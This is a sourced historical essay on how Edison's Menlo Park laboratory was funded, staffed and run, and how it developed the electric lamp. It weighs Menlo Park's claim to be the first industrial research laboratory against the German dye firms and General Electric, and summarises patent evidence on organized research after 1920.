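# Edison's Menlo Park laboratory as a precedent for automated research

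## How the Menlo Park laboratory worked, 1876 to 1882

Thomas Edison ran the Menlo Park laboratory in rural New Jersey from 1876 until about 1882. He had made his name improving telegraphs, and he built the laboratory to turn out inventions as a regular business, which is why people called it the "invention factory". He and his staff developed a telephone transmitter, the phonograph and a complete system of electric lighting there. Many writers call it the first industrial research laboratory, meaning a permanent organization whose paid staff do research intended to yield commercial products or processes. More recently, some have cited it as a precedent for using AI to scale up research. Both claims depend on how the laboratory worked, and the popular story that Edison tried thousands of materials until a lamp stayed lit is mostly wrong.

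### American invention before 1876

Most American inventors of the period worked independently, choosing their own problems and living by selling or licensing patents rather than on a research salary. American patents were inexpensive. Under the Patent Act of 1861, an inventor paid $15 to apply and $20 when the patent issued, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a Rutgers University project that edits and publishes Edison's records. A British patent cost £25, plus £150 in renewal fees to keep it for its full term. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel write in *History and Invention*, the introduction to their book on Edison's lamp, that the public attributed inventions to "ingenuity" and thought any alert person might have some.

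Millard (1991) explains in *Thomas Edison and the Theory and Practice of Innovation* that Edison knew from experience that when an inventor sold a new idea, the financier or manufacturer usually took most of the return while the inventor fought over the patent in court. Edison also thought a patent alone was worth little. Backers wanted a working model they could see and touch, and he needed machinists and tools to make one.

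From 1870, Edison asked for a shop as part of his deals. That February he signed a contract to invent for Gold & Stock, a company that sent market prices by telegraph, and two of its investors gave him the money to equip a room in Newark. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, when Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, took over Gold & Stock in 1871, Edison got a five-year contract at $2,000 a year, and backers of a rival telegraph system paid for a second shop. He wrote to his parents that one shop employed 18 men and the other would employ over 150. These shops were factories, and Edison did his experiments inside them. By then he was only partly independent as an inventor, since large companies were paying him to work on their problems.

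### Buildings, money and staff

According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, the new laboratory cost $2,500 and was ready on 25 March 1876. It was a two-story white clapboard building, a hundred feet long and thirty wide, with a machine shop occupying the ground floor. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* describes the upper floor as a single room of bottle-lined shelves and cluttered tables, with a pipe organ against the back wall for the long nights. The Henry Ford's *Menlo Park Laboratory* notes that the building at first housed the whole operation, including the office and library, and only a handful of collaborators.

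Within a year Edison was running out of money. In a letter quoted by the Thomas A. Edison Papers, he told William Orton, the president of Western Union, that the machine shop cost about $100 a week in coal, kerosene and labor and that he would have to close it without help. On 22 March 1877 Western Union agreed to pay him $150 a week, plus royalties on whatever it used, for exclusive US rights to nearly all his inventions for telegraph lines and cables. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Financing a Laboratory* reproduces the contract. When Western Union turned down the phonograph, other investors formed a phonograph company and gave Edison $10,000 to improve the machine.

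Electric light brought in much more money. In the fall of 1878, a group of Western Union investors formed the Edison Electric Light Company, which gave Edison $130,000 for experiments over two and a half years. That is about $1,000 a week, ten times what the machine shop had cost to run in 1877.

Edison spent much of the money on people and buildings. By the spring of 1878 he had 25 men, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Expanding the Laboratory*, and at the peak in 1880 he had between 50 and 60. He built a large brick machine shop, a brick office with a library of about 500 books and journals, a house for the glassblower, and a shed where kerosene lamps burned day and night to make soot for telephone parts. Sarah Jordan, his wife's stepsister, ran a boarding house for the workers. Few of the staff had degrees. *Menlo Park Employees, 1879–1880*, a list the Thomas A. Edison Papers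 compiled largely from time sheets, includes two chemists with doctorates, one of whom also worked as librarian and translator. It also includes many laborers who dug trenches or wound cable for a few weeks and left.

### Who did what

Edison "was never the lone inventor," a curator of the Edison collection at the Henry Ford Museum told Useem (2006), in *The invention factory*. Charles Batchelor, an English machinist who had worked with Edison since 1870, was his principal experimenter and did the most delicate handwork. In a recollection reprinted by NPS History, Francis Upton remembered Batchelor spending hours mounting one small filament without losing patience. John Kruesi, a Swiss-born machinist, ran the shop that turned Edison's sketches into apparatus. Kruesi's accuracy mattered because when a well-made device failed, Edison could attribute the failure to the idea rather than the workmanship.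 Upton, who arrived in November 1878, did the mathematics. He had a master's degree from Princeton and had studied in Berlin under the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz.

For the first few years, Edison was the laboratory's bottleneck because work waited on his ideas and decisions. He later testified that suggestions "generally came from me" and that assistants brought any change to him for approval. A New York Herald reporter who visited in January 1879 watched him move from bench to bench, then go upstairs to think, while men who needed a decision sat idle, sometimes for hours. Upton told his father that the work ran only a few days behind Edison, so when Edison fell ill the shop closed in the evenings. These accounts, collected in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, agree that Edison's pace limited everyone else's.

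Edison had sixty men, too many to keep waiting for his instructions, so in 1880 he began to assign each part of the lighting system to one man or one team. He gave them a general idea of what he wanted and left them to work on their own. He sometimes refused to help a promising assistant at all, so that the man would solve the problem alone. Wilson Howell's job was to find insulation for underground cables. Edison sent him to the library for two weeks, then let him order whatever materials he liked, and within ten days Howell had filled a chemist's room with small kettles of boiling compounds. *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (Works in Progress, 2023) reports that Howell and Kruesi settled on Trinidad asphalt boiled in linseed oil, with paraffin and a little beeswax.

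Written records held the laboratory's work together. Edison had notebooks placed all over the laboratory and ordered his assistants to draw and sign every experiment. From November 1878 the staff used hardbound books of about 280 pages, and several men might write in the same one, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Thomas Edison and His Papers*. Edison had first kept such records years earlier in Newark for legal reasons, because a dated, witnessed page could win a patent dispute. At Menlo Park the books also let him follow work he had not seen, and from March 1880 an office worker, Charles Mott, kept a daily journal of the whole laboratory. Each man also filled in a time sheet by project so that Edison could charge the hours to the right backer.

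### Patents and the promise

Edison is supposed to have promised "a minor invention every ten days" and a big one every six months or so. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' introduction to the laboratory instead gives the minor inventions as one every six weeks, about a quarter of that rate. Popular accounts compare the ten-day promise with a record of more than 400 patents in six years, or one every five and a half days, which would put him well ahead of his target.

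The US patents do not support the figure of 400. The Thomas A. Edison Papers number his successful applications in the order he signed them. In their list of battery patents, number 53 dates from October 1872 and number 274 from 21 June 1881, when Edison was already shifting his work to New York. Menlo Park can therefore account for at most 221 patents up to that day, or one every nine days, and some of those must belong to Newark. In October 1881, *Edison's Numerous Patents* in the New York Herald also gave a lower total, with 209 patents granted so far and over 100 pending. The figure of 400 may include foreign patents, or everything since 1868.

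The pace was also very uneven. Edison had signed only 170 of the 274 successful applications by the end of 1879. He signed the other 104 in the next eighteen months, about one every five days, compared with an average of one every three weeks over the previous seven years. The increase came when the staff was largest and had moved from looking for a lamp to building a system around it.

Patents are a poor count of inventions. Edison patented the parts of the lighting system separately, and a change to a socket counts for as much as the phonograph. Western Union had also agreed to pay all patent expenses on the work he did for it, so filing those patents cost him little. Patents also don't record everything the staff tried. Over his lifetime Edison obtained 1,093 US patents and, by the Thomas A. Edison Papers' estimate, filed another 500 to 600 applications that failed or that he abandoned.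 The notebooks contain other inventions that he never tried to patent. The Menlo Park staff also worked on ink for the blind, electric sewing machines and vacuum storage of food, none of which succeeded.

At a rate of one every six months, the laboratory would have produced about a dozen big inventions between 1876 and 1882. The usual list has three: the telephone transmitter, the phonograph and the electric light. But nobody defined "big", and the electric light was a whole industry rather than a single invention.

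### The lamp

In September 1878 Edison visited William Wallace's workshop in Connecticut and saw eight arc lamps burning at once. An arc lamp makes light with a continuous spark between two pieces of carbon. Each of Wallace's lamps was as bright as about 4,000 candles, compared with ten or twenty for a gas jet, so they suited streets but were too bright for a parlor. The alternative was incandescent light, made by running a current through a thin conductor, the filament, until it glows. Inventors had worked on incandescent lamps for forty years, but their filaments had melted or burned up.

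Within days Edison announced that he had the answer. He used platinum filaments and added a regulator, a small switch that cut the current before the metal could melt. Israel, who directs the Thomas A. Edison Papers, traces the idea to Edison's telegraph instruments, which used many such switches. The staff built dozens of regulators that fall, but the idea was a bad one, and the lamps flickered, broke or gave too little light.

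The plan for the rest of the system was much better. That September, Edison told the New York Sun that customers would send back their gas meters and turn on each light with a little spring. To let them switch off one lamp while the others stayed lit, he needed to wire the lamps in parallel, each with its own path across the main wires. But the currents through parallel lamps add up, and a large current needs thick copper wires.

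The way out was a lamp of high resistance. Take two lamps that each use 100 watts. Power equals the square of the current times the resistance, and the same formula gives the power lost as heat in the wire that feeds the lamp. With a wire of 0.1 ohm:

| Lamp resistance | Current | Voltage across the lamp | Power lost in the wire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ohms | 1 ampere | 100 volts | 0.1 watt |
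| 1 ohm | 10 amperes | 10 volts | 10 watts |

The same wire loses a hundred times as much power with the second lamp. To reduce that loss to the first lamp's level, Edison would have needed wire with a hundred times the cross-section, and so a hundred times the copper. The 1-ohm lamp fairly represents the lamps that existed. In his lamp patent, quoted in a court opinion on OpenJurist, Edison wrote that earlier inventors had used carbon rods of one to four ohms.

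Historians differ on when Edison recognized the need for high resistance. Israel describes him as confident about it almost from the start. Invention & Technology dates the discovery to the end of 1878, after the staff had studied rival systems and noticed how much current they drew. In either case, he knew what resistance he wanted most of a year before he had a filament that provided it.

Platinum could not easily provide high resistance, because a short piece has little and the long, thin spirals that would have raised it kept breaking. Early in 1879 Edison stopped building one prototype after another and began examining heated wires under a microscope. The metal seemed to absorb gas as it heated, which suggested that the filament's surroundings mattered more than its composition. He hired a German glassblower, Ludwig Böhm, to make better vacuum pumps, and by the end of the summer the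 vacuum was good enough to make regulators unnecessary. Platinum was still far too expensive, so Edison wrote to mining districts and American diplomats looking for a cheap supply, and at one point had four men trying to extract the metal from gold-mine sand.

The better vacuum made carbon worth trying again. Carbon is cheap and has a high resistance, but it had burned away in earlier lamps. The laboratory had plenty of it in the soot from the kerosene lamps, and Edison noticed that he could roll this lampblack into a thread. Batchelor then spent two weeks trying to wind the thread into spirals, without success.

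In the early hours of 22 October 1879 the staff tried something simpler, a straight piece of cotton sewing thread, charred and sealed in a vacuum. Its resistance was 113 ohms at the start. It burned for thirteen and a half hours at low power. The staff then turned up the current until it gave at least 30 candles, and after another hour the bulb overheated and cracked. The Thomas A. Edison Papers quote Batchelor's notes on the test. On the same day Upton recorded that an inch of thread a hundredth of an inch thick could give 100 ohms, and calculated how much power such a lamp would need. The famous forty-hour lamp seems to be a legend, as Invention & Technology found no evidence of it in the laboratory's records.

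The search through natural materials began only then. By 27 October Batchelor had carbonized twenty materials, including cork, flax, coconut shell and fishing line. By 16 November the best lamp had a horseshoe of carbonized cardboard, and the public came to see lamps of this type on New Year's Eve. Bamboo came much later. In a *Notebook Entry* of July 1880, Charles Flammer recorded one of the first bamboo filaments, cut from the top of a fan, and numbered the lamp 1260. Edison later sent explorers abroad to look for the best variety of bamboo.

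The figure of more than 6,000 rejected specimens comes from Edmund Morris's biography of Edison, quoted in Works in Progress. The magazine places the search in the summer of 1879, before the thread lamp, but the notebooks rule out that date. Lamp numbers had reached only 1260 by July 1880, so most of the 6,000 were presumably fiber samples that never reached a bulb, or else the count continues well past that summer. Whatever the exact number, nearly all of the search came after the thread lamp had worked and was meant to make that lamp last longer.

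Most of the labor of 1880 went into the other parts of the lighting system, including generators, meters, fuses, sockets, and underground conductors. The staff laid out a one-third-scale model of a Manhattan lighting district in the fields around the laboratory, and two weeks of rain ruined the first buried lines. By the spring of 1881 Edison had spent over $200,000 on research and development, by Israel's figures, and the first power station in New York cost another $500,000 to install.

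### Tesla's complaint

The electrical engineer Nikola Tesla thought most of this labor was unnecessary. He said that Edison, looking for a needle in a haystack, would examine "straw after straw" without first reasoning about where it was likely to be, and that he could have avoided 90 percent of the work with "just a little theory and calculation". Tesla Universe's *Tesla Says Edison Was an Empiricist* reprints the remarks.

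Tesla joined Edison in the spring of 1884, more than four years after the thread lamp, to design motors and generators, and he quit in disgust when his arc-lighting system did not bring the reward he expected, according to the Gotham Center's *Places of Invention*. His haystack comparison may well fit what he saw in 1884, but it leaves out the most important step in developing the lamp. Edison calculated, without advanced physics, that he needed parallel circuits and a high-resistance filament, which ruled out the kind of lamp most of his rivals were building. He and Kruesi later used the same kind of circuit reasoning to rearrange the street mains into a pattern that saved seven-eighths of the copper.

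Other steps were trial and error, some of them unavoidably, because no one in 1880 could have predicted from theory which plant fiber would glow longest once charred. Howell's kettle experiments were also mostly trial and error, although he began with two weeks of reading. Edison arrived at the vacuum in a third way, by looking closely at why his filaments failed.

Tesla's complaint that a little theory would have saved Edison 90 percent of his labor is most justified for the fall of 1878, when Edison had hardly looked at earlier work on incandescent lamps and let his staff build one regulator after another. It also applies in part to his work on platinum. Once he knew he wanted about 100 ohms, the metal's price and low resistance gave him good reason to drop it, but he kept using it until the fall of 1879. However, the platinum work produced the vacuum pumps, and without them carbon would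 have burned up as it had in earlier lamps. A better theorist might have skipped platinum and so never developed the pumps. Theory would surely have saved appreciably less than 90 percent of the labor, though nobody can say how much.

Friedel and Israel also warn against the opposite mistake of portraying Edison as a modern research manager carrying out a plan. They call the search "a bold, even foolhardy, plunge into the unknown". They are especially critical of the memoirs that Francis Jehl, a laboratory assistant, published nearly sixty years later. Those memoirs are the source for many of the best-known scenes of Edison and Upton arguing over theory.

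### The move to New York

The success of the lighting system drew Edison and his staff away from Menlo Park. In 1881 Edison was in Manhattan nearly every day planning the power station on Pearl Street, and he moved his family there. Kruesi left to run the company that made the underground conductors. In the spring of 1882 the lamp factory moved from Menlo Park to Harrison, New Jersey. In September, the month the Pearl Street station opened, Edison rented space for a laboratory in lower Manhattan and gave up what the Thomas A. Edison Papers call "the pretense of working" at Menlo Park. He built a much larger laboratory at West Orange a few years later and never went back. The main building at Menlo Park became a dance hall and then a chicken farm, and most of it collapsed in 1913, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation. The office and library burned down in 1919, and scavengers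 took the machine shop apart for its bricks.

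## Whether Menlo Park was the first industrial research laboratory

Menlo Park is one of several laboratories that writers have called the first industrial research laboratory. The other main candidates are the laboratories of the German dye companies, which date from about the same years, and General Electric's, which opened in 1900. Writers mostly agree on the dates but disagree about what counts as an industrial research laboratory.

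### The rival claims

Ashish Arora, a professor at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, calls Menlo Park the first industrial research and development laboratory in an interview for the school's *The New Architecture of American Innovation*. He says companies had previously relied on outside inventors, whereas Edison put chemists, physicists, engineers and craftsmen to work as a team. Arora and Sharon Belenzon, also a professor at Fuqua, begin their 2026 commentary in *Science* with Edison. *American Affairs* also calls Menlo Park the first such laboratory in the world, because Edison brought science and product development together in one organization.

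In a 2026 study of American patents, Hartog and co-authors trace the industrial research laboratory to the German-speaking world. The Complexity Science Hub's summary of the study, *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*, places Edison among the craft inventors, who worked by trial and error and often relied on relatives or a few trusted collaborators. That description poorly fits Menlo Park in 1880, when Edison had divided work on the lighting system among more than fifty men. The summary also dates the idea's arrival in the United States to the early 1920s, which is too late. The idea spread in the 1920s, but *The Discursive Legitimation of New Ideas* (Pithan, 2019) notes that an American trade journal already considered the industrial research laboratory "firmly established" in 1913.

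Many historians credit General Electric (GE) or the telephone company AT&T, rather than Menlo Park, with the first industrial research laboratory. According to *A History of Edison's West Orange Laboratory 1887-1931* (Millard and Carlson, 1987), they do so because those companies hired formally trained scientists and advertised their laboratories as places for basic research. If neither is required, GE's laboratory was not the first even in the United States. The Pennsylvania Railroad set up a chemistry laboratory in 1875, a year before Menlo Park opened, although it was for analyzing and testing materials.

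The name doesn't settle the matter either. In *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, Homburg (1992) could find no use of "research laboratory" for an industrial laboratory earlier than one in a Paris trade directory of 1865. Companies later used the term very freely. When the US National Research Council surveyed industrial laboratories in 1920, it let each company decide what counted as research and warned that some of the entries probably did not qualify.

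### The German dye laboratories

In the late 1850s chemists learned to make bright dyes from coal tar, and manufacturers in several countries rushed into the business. Not all the founders were scientists. Friedrich Engelhorn, who founded BASF in 1865, had trained as a goldsmith and then run a gas works. *German Industry and Global Enterprise* (Abelshauser, von Hippel and colleagues, 2004) argues that a dye company could last only if it turned new science into products very quickly or had its own systematic research program. By the eve of the First World War, German companies made more than 80 percent of the world's synthetic dyes.

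Arora mentions that German chemical companies began hiring academic chemists in the late 1860s. If those chemists were doing research, the Germans were well ahead of Edison. An earlier historian, John Beer, described the hiring at BASF and its competitor Hoechst as the acquisition of a research staff, but Homburg thinks he was wrong. University-trained chemists had worked in industry since the start of the century, but as managers, analysts and production supervisors, and only rarely in research. Homburg dates the first German research organizations to between 1877 and 1883, after some groundwork by British and French companies. One British company, the Atlas Dye Works, seems to have had a research chemist from 1874.

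For Homburg, the crucial step toward a research laboratory is a hierarchy in which one chemist directs the research of others, so he does not count every room where a chemist did experiments. He suggests that companies may not have used the term "research laboratory" until there were three or four assistants.

Germany's first national patent law, passed in 1877, helps to explain the timing, and its effects did not require an American example. Pithan, following Homburg, describes how the law created a market for patents just as the number of academic chemists was growing and competition between companies was producing more discoveries. Companies now needed people who could judge whether a patent was worth having. Cramer's *Patent Law, Research, and Competitiveness* summarizes the usual account, in which the leading companies then put chemists into research laboratories, patented the results,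 and gained cheaper processes and new dyes.

The laboratories varied widely. At BASF, research grew up around Heinrich Caro, a chemist who had spent years in the British dye industry. Hoechst had 25 chemists in its works and laboratories in 1880, and another 25 boys and workers to assist in the laboratories. AGFA, in Berlin, got much of its research from university chemists in Bonn and Berlin. Bayer hired the young chemist Carl Duisberg in 1883 and opened a new main laboratory in 1891, which *The Bayer Story* (Verg, Plumpe and Schultheis, 1988) calls "the heart of research".

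### How Menlo Park compares

| | Menlo Park, 1876–1882 | German dye laboratories, from 1877 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the problems | Edison, within fields his backers paid for | The company, partly by studying competitors' patent applications |
| Trained scientists | A handful | University or polytechnic chemists, with less-trained helpers |
| Separate from production | Yes, though a lamp factory later stood nearby | A separate unit inside a manufacturing company |
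| Who owned the results | Edison, who signed many of them over to backers | Usually the company |
| Could outlive its founder | No | Yes |

Edison had more freedom to choose his problems than the German chemists did, but less than his reputation suggests. Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* classes him as an independent inventor because he could move from one field to another, whereas a company laboratory had to serve the company's products. Yet Western Union and the lighting investors paid for particular kinds of work, and Edison set the phonograph aside when the lighting money arrived. August Bernthsen, a chemist at BASF's main laboratory, wanted the production departments to tell him what the business needed, but was told to read competitors' patent applications instead.

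The contrast in ownership is also less sharp than it looks in the table. American patents went to individuals, who could sell or license them to a company, so Edison's name on a patent does not show who controlled it. In Germany, too, AGFA often took out patents in the name of Carl Martius, one of its founders. Homburg cites Bayer records from 1884 that cover royalties as well as salaries, so some German chemists were apparently earning money from their own inventions, as an independent inventor would.

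The largest difference between Menlo Park and BASF is whether research could continue without the founder. Menlo Park could not do without Edison, and it emptied once he had business in New York. BASF's founder, Engelhorn, was not a chemist, so the company's research had to depend on people it hired and could replace.

The German companies therefore have the better claim to the first corporate laboratory, meaning a research department inside a large company. Menlo Park has a good claim under a looser definition, a paid team that invents for profit, because it opened a year before the earliest date Homburg gives for Germany. But that definition may also include the Paris laboratory of 1865, and too little is known about that laboratory to say. The claim that Edison was the first to bring scientists into commercial work is weaker still, since chemists had been working in factories for decades.

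### Whitehead's "method of invention"

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. Writers on innovation often connect the remark with Edison. MIT Technology Review's *Reinventing Invention* (2004), for example, says he meant the systematic method that led to research universities, industrial laboratories and "individual inventors such as Thomas Edison".

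The original passage, in the chapter *The Nineteenth Century* of Whitehead's *Science and the Modern World* (1925), does not mention Edison. Whitehead attributes the whole change to new scientific information. He describes the method as a disciplined way of getting from a scientific idea to a finished product by attacking one difficulty after another. He credits the English middle class with first putting modern technology into practice, but the Germans with explicitly understanding the method. He writes that progress in their technological schools and universities "did not have to wait for the occasional genius".

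So Whitehead was praising German technical training, and a laboratory that depended on one man's ideas is close to the opposite of that. The passage is not evidence for the dye companies' laboratories either, because its subject is how a country produces professionals. Whitehead mentions synthetic dyes only in a list of details that he says can be neglected.

### From Menlo Park to West Orange

Edison did not think of Menlo Park as a finished model. After leaving it, he worked out of factories in Manhattan and Harrison, and in December 1887 he and his staff started work in a new laboratory at West Orange, New Jersey. It had a three-story main building 250 feet long and four smaller buildings for electrical work, chemistry, storage and metallurgy. The laboratory cost about $180,000, roughly seventy times as much as the first building at Menlo Park. Edison planned for more than 100 staff, when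 the Bell telephone company's laboratory had 29 and the Pennsylvania Railroad's had no more than 30. These figures come from Millard and Carlson, who conclude that no other nineteenth-century American laboratory matched its size or ambition.

Edison wanted his West Orange laboratory to direct a manufacturing empire. It would perfect an invention and design the special machinery to make it, and factories next door would manufacture it. In later corporate laboratories, researchers instead supported products that the company already sold. West Orange also remained Edison's personal property until he died in 1931. It cost about $80,000 a year to run, and he expected his own companies to cover less than half of that. He had to raise the rest by selling research to other investors.

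Some of the work at West Orange was science. Arthur Kennelly and Reginald Fessenden studied electromagnetism there without an immediate product in mind, though Edison refused to let Fessenden publish. Millard and Carlson use this work to argue against any definition of industrial research that depends on academic science. They point out that in the 1880s the people who built and ran electrical equipment were often ahead of the universities, and that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started its electrical engineering department with equipment Edison had donated. This is a fair objection to the claim that industrial research began with GE. It gives weaker support to Menlo Park's claim to have preceded the German laboratories, because university training already mattered a great deal in dye chemistry.

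### General Electric's laboratory

General Electric grew out of Edison's lighting business, but it seems not to have kept his methods. It was formed in 1892, when Edison General Electric merged with a competitor, Thomson-Houston. Thomson-Houston's managers took nearly all the top positions, and Edison soon withdrew. For most of the 1890s the new company bought its inventions from outsiders and kept competitors away with lawsuits and price agreements.

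Pithan traces the laboratory to a campaign by Charles Steinmetz, GE's chief engineer. GE's electrical patents were about to expire, and European inventors were developing better lamps. Steinmetz asked for a chemical laboratory in 1897 and again in 1898, without success. He then won over the company's patent attorney, Albert Davis, who argued that doing the research would cost less than buying someone else's patents. Elihu Thomson, the inventor behind Thomson-Houston, supported them and also wanted the laboratory to look for new scientific principles. The directors agreed on condition that GE found the right man to run it, because they feared it might otherwise be "a machine for spending money".

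GE chose Willis Whitney, an MIT chemist with a doctorate from Leipzig, to run its laboratory, and at first he came only two days a week. GE told its shareholders that the laboratory would do only original research, but Whitney's staff were soon solving problems for the engineering and manufacturing departments. A strict scientific definition of a research laboratory would therefore exclude much of the GE laboratory's early work too.

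Unlike Menlo Park, GE's laboratory kept working without its leader. After a financial panic in 1907, GE cut the laboratory's budget by 41 percent and dismissed a third of the professional staff. Whitney, the director, had a nervous breakdown, and his colleague William Coolidge ran the laboratory until Whitney recovered.

### Did later laboratories copy Edison?

The historian Paul Israel writes in *Edison's new approach to invention* (1998) that Edison was the first to realize that invention could become more regular and predictable. He adds that Edison's model influenced the leaders of GE and AT&T, who later replaced it with one based on science.

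Menlo Park plausibly had a general influence on later corporate laboratories, since every American executive knew about Edison, but evidence that they copied it is much harder to find. Homburg sees no direct historical connection between Edison's laboratory and GE's. Pithan reports that GE built its laboratory virtually from scratch, without modeling it on Edison's, and thinks Menlo Park had more in common with the consulting firms that sold research to other companies. The men who pushed for the GE laboratory had not risen through Edison's organization.

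The evidence for a German model is better but incomplete. Whitney, Coolidge and GE's best-known scientist, Irving Langmuir, all did their graduate work in Germany. But Steinmetz did not mention any German company's laboratory in his proposal to the directors, and no surviving document shows that he knew of one. The clearest case is the explosives company Du Pont, where in 1903 the executive Arthur Moxham argued for a central laboratory by pointing to successful ones in Germany and England.

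Edison probably had more influence on the electrical inventors of the 1880s. Millard and Carlson say his lamp proved that there was money in invention, and that several electrical laboratories followed. Edward Weston's laboratory in Newark was much like Edison's but smaller, with a machine shop, an electrical room and a chemistry laboratory. Even this resemblance may not come from imitation, because Edison had learned to invent in the machine shops of the telegraph industry, and other electrical inventors came out of similar shops.

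By the time Edison died, the leaders of industrial research considered him a figure from the past. Several of them appraised his work in *Science* soon after his death and, according to Israel, took the view that organized research had replaced his cut-and-try methods. These men ran the laboratories that had supposedly overtaken him, so they were hardly neutral. They also skipped over the skilled teamwork and planning at Menlo Park. Still, Israel agrees that Edison never recognized how much industrial research had changed.

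The lamp supports the directors' view, though organized science took some time to outdo Edison's approach. In 1906 GE had to buy German patents on a tungsten filament. Coolidge later found a way to make tungsten ductile, which gave the company a more durable lamp. Langmuir, who arrived in 1909, studied what happens at the surface of a glowing filament. Edison had examined heated wires under a microscope thirty years earlier for much the same reason, and had taken the work far enough to get a working lamp. Langmuir's research produced more efficient lamps and won him a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

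## What organized research did to the pace of invention

GE's lamps show that a research laboratory could outdo Edison's methods on one product. *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024; published in *Research Policy* in 2026) provides the broadest evidence on American invention as a whole. It finds that the way Americans invented changed sharply in the early 1920s, more than forty years after Menlo Park opened.

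### The break of the early 1920s

Hartog and his co-authors digitized half a million pages of patent office yearbooks to collect the inventors, places and owners of nearly 1.6 million patents granted between 1856 and 1953. They found about 46 percent of the inventors in the US census, which listed their occupation, age and birthplace. They identified laboratories from the National Research Council's surveys, which began in 1920.

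The measure of novelty uses the patent office's 474 broad technology classes. A patent counts as novel if no earlier patent listed the same combination of classes. This identifies unusual inventions, which aren't necessarily useful. It is still informative, because patents that other researchers had identified as breakthroughs from their text were 84 percent more likely to list a new combination. The share of novel patents fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose quickly from 1920 to 1950. It rose in every broad field of technology, and rose most in newer ones such as electronics and chemistry.

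Teamwork among inventors increased just as abruptly. Until the early 1920s the share of patents with more than one inventor had, if anything, been falling slightly. Nearly all of the increase between 1920 and 1945 came from patents owned by companies, especially those with laboratories. Nineteenth-century co-inventors were often relatives, judging by their surnames, and a common pairing was a machinist and a factory operative. After 1920 a typical pair was an electrical and a mechanical engineer, or a chemist and a chemical engineer.

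Over 90 percent of these team patents named just two people, and the measure misses any contributors who weren't named. In 1880 more than fifty men worked on the lighting system at Menlo Park, but Edison took out most of the patents alone, so their work would appear in these data as that of a solo inventor. Some of the apparent rise in teamwork may therefore be a change in who got credit.

By the 1940s, engineers made up 0.7 percent of the American labor force and produced 25 percent of patents. People reported their own occupations to the census, so some of these engineers may have been mechanics with a newer title, but the pattern held when Hartog and colleagues added closely related occupations. The share of patents citing academic papers rose from under 0.1 percent in the nineteenth century to over 2 percent in the 1940s. That share is still very small, although patents rarely cited anything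 before the mid-1940s.

Laboratories seem to have helped mainly by making teams more likely to produce novel inventions. Between 1856 and 1945, 5.4 percent of patents listed a new combination of broad patent classes, a measure of novelty. The rate for teams at companies with laboratories was 3.3 percentage points higher than for solo inventors who were not engineers and had no company behind them. Teams without a company did no better than those solo inventors. The advantage of laboratory teams was about the same before and after 1920, so novelty rose because more invention moved into companies and laboratories, not because their teams improved.

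The new system also changed where invention happened and who took part. Invention had spread out from the largest cities in the late nineteenth century, but in the twentieth it concentrated again in a few big cities, many in what is now called the Rust Belt. Women's share of inventors stayed below 2 percent throughout the period. It rose slowly until the end of the First World War and then fell, entirely because of patents owned by companies. By the 1940s women's share was about one-fifth as high among company inventors as among independent inventors, and one-seventh as high in laboratories. The share of foreign-born inventors fell everywhere after 1920, mostly because immigrants were a shrinking part of the population, but it fell much faster in companies and laboratories.

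### How much the laboratories caused

The study describes trends and correlations and, by its own account, "can only hint at causal relations". The effect of the First World War is especially hard to separate from that of the laboratories because the war came just before the break. The British blockade cut off German dyes and chemicals, which persuaded American companies that they needed their own research, and after the war the government helped them compete with German firms. The study treats all this as background and does not compare industries that the war affected heavily with those it did not affect.

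Education is a different problem because it changed gradually. College enrollment rose from 4 percent of 18-year-olds in 1900 to 8 percent in 1920 and 16 percent in 1940. Hartog and colleagues argue that slow changes like this one made the laboratories possible but cannot explain such a sudden break. They seem right about the timing, but the laboratories needed trained engineers, so the data cannot separate the effect of the laboratories from that of education.

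The study accounts for electrification only through a control for the field of technology. Allowing for differences between fields in each year shrinks the advantage of company and laboratory teams by about a third, so part of the advantage came from working in fields where new combinations were more common. The break is at least not an artifact of the laboratory surveys, which also begin in 1920, because the overall figures for novelty, teams and engineers do not use those surveys.

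These measures are all shares of patents, so they show what kind of invention Americans did but not how fast they did it. To measure the pace, economists usually look at productivity. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) cites Robert Gordon's figures for American workers' output per hour, which grew by 1.79 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, the first rate multiplies output per hour by about 2.4 and the second by about 4.

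The period of fast growth coincided with the best years of the corporate laboratory, while Menlo Park and the first decades of GE's laboratory fell in the slower period before it. Gordon attributes the fast growth to the development of older inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. Corporate laboratories did much of that development, so electrification and organized research overlap as explanations.

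### Companies and independent inventors

In 1885, nine years after Menlo Park opened, the head of American Bell Telephone's patent department wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". Most large American companies seem to have agreed. They had laboratories, but used them to test materials, solve production problems and judge inventions that outsiders offered.

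Buying inventions became harder as technology grew more complex. In the 1910s Du Pont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because it did not understand the process well enough. It eventually needed a joint venture with a British manufacturer that knew the process, according to Arora and colleagues.

American universities could not help companies much with research. By 1897 Americans had earned only 73 doctorates in physics and 101 in chemistry. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) uses company records from the 1920s and 1930s to argue that companies did their own science to make up for weak universities. These companies tended to be large and technically advanced, with few competitors, and were especially likely to invest in sciences where American universities lagged. Manufacturers employed 2,775 scientists and engineers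 in 1921 and 45,941 in 1946.

Independent inventors lost ground but did not disappear. *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D*, a business history paper, argues against the view, suggested in a 1927 New York Times editorial, that corporate scientists had replaced the "garret inventor". The paper's examples include Chester Carlson, who invented the Xerox photocopier, and Samuel Ruben, whose work led to Duracell batteries.

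Works in Progress' *Whatever happened to the industrial R&D lab?* reports that the Great Depression caused a large and lasting drop in independent invention, while the big laboratories kept hiring through the 1930s. Some of the growth in the laboratories' share of invention may therefore have come from their access to money during the Depression rather than from a better way of inventing.

### More researchers for the same rate of progress

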